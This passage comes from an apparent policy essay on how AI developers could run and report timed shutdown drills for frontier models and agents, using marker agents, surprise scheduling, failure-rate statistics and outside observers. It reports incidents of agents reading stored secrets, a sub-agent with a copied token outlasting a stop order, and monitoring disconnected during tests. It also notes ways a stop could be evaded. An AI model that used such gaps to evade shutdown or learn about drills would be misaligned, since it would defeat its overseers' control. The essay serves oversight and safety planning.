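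Halting a system also does not undo damage already done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the ability to interrupt a harmful process and the ability to recover from it as separate capacities, and the distinction applies to ordinary incidents as well. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines, replace its credentials and check that nobody had tampered with its published software, but it could not take back the source code. OpenAI set about removing the files that the agents had left in an outside account, but this would not delete any copies that other people may have made while the files were public.

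## How could a developer test its stop time and report the result?

A time limit is useful only to a developer that knows how long it takes to stop its system. The developer can measure this before an emergency by running a drill triggered by something harmless that looks dangerous, similar to the cloud companies' game days.

No developer, auditor or government institute seems to have published a report of a timed shutdown drill on a frontier model. The closest evidence is a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, which asked companies what emergency measures they had in place. xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI both ticked a box saying they had tested a full rollback in the past year and could do one worldwide within 12 hours, but neither gave a measured time. OpenAI answered in its own words and cited its reversal of the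 GPT-4o update, which had taken about 24 hours. None of the three claimed to have held a full live emergency drill.

Developers have promised exercises in the past. In its first safety framework, OpenAI (2023) recommended safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how its emergency responses would hold up under commercial pressure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, lists the inability to shut down a model among the severe risks but describes no shutdown test. Anthropic promised in an earlier safety policy to run exercises for emergencies, including ones that would require restricting access to a deployed model. The governance measures in the later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* do not include that promise. Both companies may hold drills without publishing them.

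Some existing tests and exercises sound similar but don't measure stop time. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether an agent obeys a request to stop, inserted at a chosen point in a recorded conversation. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse or check that the request is genuine. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes sessions in which participants talked through a crisis involving a fictional model that criminals were exploiting. They spent much of the time discussing when such attacks amount to a national crisis. That discussion could help people decide faster in a real crisis, but it doesn't show how long the servers take to stop.

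### Preparing the drill

The team begins by listing every running copy, access route and credential. Besides developers, deployers and users, Ansari counts people who fine-tune a model or build agent software around it, and these people may have copies or keys that the developer doesn't know about. The team should also check its list against billing records and network traffic, because a list taken only from the tool that will carry out the stop will leave out anything missing from that tool.

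A colleague can test the team's list of running agents by starting 20 agents through ordinary routes without telling the team. If the team finds 16 of them, it has probably missed about a fifth of the real agents too, assuming real ones are no harder to find. Copies that customers run on their own machines should stay on the list, marked as out of reach, because leaving them out would make coverage look better than it is.

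Next the organisers choose the scope, which could be one agent, one model or all models, and write down what counts as stopped. They also set a time limit based on the harm they are worried about. A drill fails if the stop takes longer than the limit, or if anything in scope is still acting after staff declare the stop complete.

They then place *marker agents*, harmless agents that do nothing except log each action with a timestamp. A marker that acts once a second shows when it stopped to within about a second. The log should sit on a separate server that the markers can add to but not edit, and that server's clock should supply all the times, because clocks on different machines can disagree. Several kinds of marker are needed to catch different faults:

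| Marker | What it does | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Calls the model every second | A server that the order missed |
| Queueing | Schedules small jobs for the next two hours | Work that continues without the agent |
| Delegating | Starts a sub-agent and gives it a token | Credentials that nobody recorded |
| Switching | Tries another route when one refuses it | A route left open |
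| Reseller | Reaches the model through a cloud company | Delay at another firm |

The markers should ignore requests to stop, so that the drill measures the outside controls rather than the agents' compliance. They also shouldn't carry a label that identifies them as part of a drill. Otherwise the stop tool could select them by that label, and the drill wouldn't show whether the company can stop agents outside a drill.

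### Running it

One marker sets off the alarm by taking a forbidden but safe action, such as contacting an outside address that the organisers own. Because the organisers caused this first "harmful" action, they know the exact second it happened, unlike investigators of a real incident.

Organisers should draw the date and hour of each drill at random. A 40-hour working week covers only 24 per cent of the week's 168 hours, so if trouble is equally likely at any hour, about nine of every twelve drills should fall outside office hours. The three real alerts that OpenAI received on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July 2026 all came at weekends.

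In some drills, the person who normally gives the order should be unreachable. This may expose gaps in the rota, or show that no one else has the authority to give the order. Carlucci and colleagues examined what developers had published about their internal controls and found a power to pause or restrict a system, but the documents named only who could expand a deployment, not who could shrink it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly found that developers' frameworks sometimes lacked clear decision authority. Both findings concern published documents, and the companies may have settled the matter internally. A drill on a Sunday night with the usual manager unreachable would show whether they had.

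The responders should believe the alarm is real, so they could shut down the live service. To prevent this, the organisers can arrange for the stop command to reach only the markers and a set of test servers during the drill. Someone who knows about the drill also needs to sit with the responders and step in before they phone a reseller or warn customers. If surprise drills are frequent, staff may start to assume that a real alarm is another drill. A firm rule that everyone completes the stop before asking whether it was a drill would help.

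The log should record the times of six events: the first harmful action, the alert, the first decision about the alert (which may be to carry on), the order to stop, the last action by any marker, and the staff's declaration that nothing is running.

Afterwards the responders search for anything they have missed. The organisers know where the markers are, so they can grade the search. They should keep watching for longer than the slowest credential takes to stop working. In Leon's trials, a deleted Google API key took nearly 23 minutes. Declaring the all-clear too early is worse than taking too long, because people then stop looking.

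The drill ends with a restart, which the organisers also time. They check that the stopped markers stay stopped, that queued jobs do not all run at once, and that legitimate users who lost access have it back. Somebody has to approve the restart, and the restart time includes the time spent finding that person.

### Testing a full withdrawal without cutting off customers

It is easy to stop a few markers without disturbing anybody. Withdrawing a popular model from everyone is different, and few companies would do it for practice. A developer could use three substitutes, each of which leaves out part of the real thing:

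| Substitute | How it works | What it fails to test |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated region | Move customers elsewhere, then stop the model throughout one region | Sending the order worldwide; resellers in other regions; normal traffic |
| Retired model | When an old model reaches its retirement date, withdraw it everywhere at once and time it | The surprise and the decision; heavy use, since most customers have already moved |
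| Planned maintenance | Warn customers, then halt the current model for a few minutes at a quiet hour | Detection and decision; customers' agents that would normally be busy |

The retired model is probably the most useful of the three for measuring execution time, because the developer already plans to withdraw it and the withdrawal goes through the real gateways and resellers. Outside testers could run a script like Willison's on every route and publish the minute each one stopped responding. But an old model may have a tenth of the servers of a new one, and its customers will have had months to stop using it.

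A developer could get a reasonable first estimate of its stop time by adding the decision time from a surprise drill to the execution time from a model's retirement. The estimate would miss anything that happens only when a withdrawal is both unexpected and real, such as thousands of customers calling to ask what is wrong while engineers try to carry it out.

### OpenAI's planned shutdown tools

A developer can test a complete stop most easily on its internal evaluations, since no customers depend on them. OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task, or automatically when staff do not answer an alert. These tools could make such tests routine.

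OpenAI also intends to define which teams must handle which kinds of behaviour, and to decide who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system and approve its return. It plans to run automated probes that regularly check whether its detection controls work. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company told two House Democrats about its work on automated shutdown.

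Selecting evaluations by workload, agent or task works only if the records are correct. An order to halt one type would miss an evaluation filed under the wrong type, much as the overlooked checkpoint was missed until 29 July. OpenAI could test for this by planting a few markers with missing or incorrect records and checking whether the tool finds them. OpenAI's description of the tool includes no target time for a halt, so a drill would also give the company a first figure to improve on.

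### How many drills are enough?

One successful drill shows that a stop can work, but says little about how often it will fail. Suppose each drill has the same chance p of failing. The chance that n drills in a row all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record that long would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

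| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A year of flawless monthly drills is therefore consistent with a stop that fails more than one time in five. If one drill fails, the developer would need 93 drills in total, with no other failures, to bring the bound back to 5 per cent. The developer should choose the number of drills in advance, because continuing until the record looks good invalidates the bound.

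Running 59 drills also lets the developer estimate how long most stops will take. Suppose 5 per cent of all stops take longer than some time T. The chance that all 59 drills finish within T is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the slowest drill took at least as long as T, and so that no more than 5 per cent of stops will take longer than that drill. With only 12 drills, the limit at the same confidence rises from 5 per cent to about 22 per cent.

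All of this assumes that the drills are independent and representative of real emergencies, but neither is likely. The same people respond each time and get better with practice. The same software fault can spoil ten drills or go unnoticed in all ten. Organisers avoid holding drills during outages, when a real emergency may well occur. The harmless markers used in drills also do not hide themselves or steal new credentials, as a real system might.

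Testing varied scenarios is more informative than repeating one scenario many times, as a test of Anthropic's monitoring illustrates. Axios reports that the company tried 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitoring missed the same half in every trial and caught only eight every time. A team that repeated one of those eight 59 times might record 59 successes. The formula would then put the failure rate below 5 per cent, despite the attacks that the monitoring always missed.

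Drills also go out of date. At one a week, 59 drills take more than a year, and a frontier developer will probably have replaced its model by then. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a new model can change how agents behave overnight, while the monitoring is still set up for the old one. A developer can partly address this by automating the steps of the drill that need no people. Software that stops a few markers every night completes 59 tests of execution in two months, but there will always be less evidence about how tired people make decisions at three in the morning.

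### A one-page report

The results should fit on a page that a customer or an official can read. Here is one for an invented developer, which believes that its worst plausible fault would do irreversible harm after three hours and has set its limit at half of that:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Scope | Withdrawal of one model in an isolated region, with customers moved elsewhere |
| Dates | 12 unannounced drills, October 2025 to September 2026; 9 outside office hours |
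| Coverage in the worst drill | 47 of 48 running copies; 6 of 6 access routes; 30 of 31 credentials |
| Out of reach | Copies run privately by 3 licensees |
| Detection time | Median 4 minutes; worst 31 |
| Decision time | Median 11 minutes; worst 52 |
| Execution time | Median 9 minutes; worst 38 |
| Whole stop time | Median 27 minutes; worst 96 |
| Verification time | Median 25 minutes; worst 70 |
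| Restart | Median 40 minutes; worst 125 |
| Residual activity | In March, a sub-agent acted for 64 minutes after the order |
| Failures | 1 of 12 drills exceeded the 90-minute limit; upper bound on the failure rate 34% |
| Changes | New model version in August; 2 drills since then, both successful |
| Observer | Outside auditor, present at 4 drills, with access to all 12 logs |

The whole stop time needs its own line because readers cannot calculate it from the lines above. The three medians add up to 24 minutes, not 27, because the middle result for each interval comes from a different drill. The three worst times add up to 121 minutes, but they did not all occur on the same night.

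The 96 minutes came from the March drill. Detection took 12 minutes and the decision took 20. Stopping every component named in the order took another 38, for a total of 70. But a sub-agent with a copied token was missing from the inventory and kept running for another 26 minutes. Coverage of copies was 98 per cent, and the remaining 2 per cent put the developer over its limit.

The line about changes may be the most important. If the August version behaves so differently that the earlier drills no longer count, the developer has only two successes, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 78 per cent.

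The same form would suit real stops. An August 2026 letter to OpenAI, published by the Office of Representative Casar (2026), included a question about when the company had fully stopped the agent in the Hugging Face incident. According to a later letter from the same office, key questions were still unanswered. A developer that filled in the form after every serious stop would have the stop time ready to report.

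### Cheating, secrecy and observers

A developer can make its result look better in many ways, such as warning the night shift, choosing easy scenarios, giving the markers a fast route to the off switch, or starting the clock only when someone gives the order to stop. The simplest is to label failed drills as practice and leave them out of the report. If one in five of a developer's stops fails, 24 drills will produce about five failures, but the developer could publish only 12 successful drills and claim the 22 per cent bound.

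Registering each drill with an outsider beforehand would prevent most of this, if the report accounts for every registered drill, including any that the organisers abandoned. The outsider could also pick the hour and hide some of the markers. Monitoring has to run as it does on an ordinary day. Casar's second letter mentioned reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some of OpenAI's earlier tests, and a drill held under those conditions would provide no useful information about detection.

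The agents could spoil a drill if they learned about it. OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets in July, so the developer should keep the schedule and the list of markers where no agent can reach them, possibly on paper.

Publishing everything would help attackers by showing them which route the stop missed and how slowly staff respond at night. Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing summary or redacted figures, such as the time from alert to intervention, and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence. The one-page report could give the median and worst times, while only the auditor would see which token the sub-agent had used. An attacker would still learn that the worst stop took 96 minutes, but that advantage is modest compared with the value to a hospital that has to plan for a sudden withdrawal.

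Developers can also use redaction to hide embarrassing information. Anthropic's current policy for its risk reports has a sensible safeguard against this. The company discloses that each redaction exists, aims to give a brief reason, and has outside reviewers comment on whether the redactions were justified. These reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and are free to publish criticism of it. They would also make good observers for a drill, although Anthropic selects them and a regulator might prefer to choose the observers.

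Letting an outside evaluator watch a stop drill would be less intrusive than the access some developers have already given. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR stated whether anything redacted had mattered to its conclusions. Axios reports that METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

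But such access depends on the developer's consent. In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter to OpenAI that cited reports of the company restricting independent auditing of its agents' conduct. An observer provides little check if the developer can exclude them after a bad drill, so the agreement should cover a fixed number of drills and guarantee the right to publish the results.

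Observers also need to watch without alerting the responders. An auditor who books a flight and a visitor's pass reveals the test date. A permanent, read-only copy of the marker log would let the auditor watch remotely, even at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when the responders have no reason to expect an observer.
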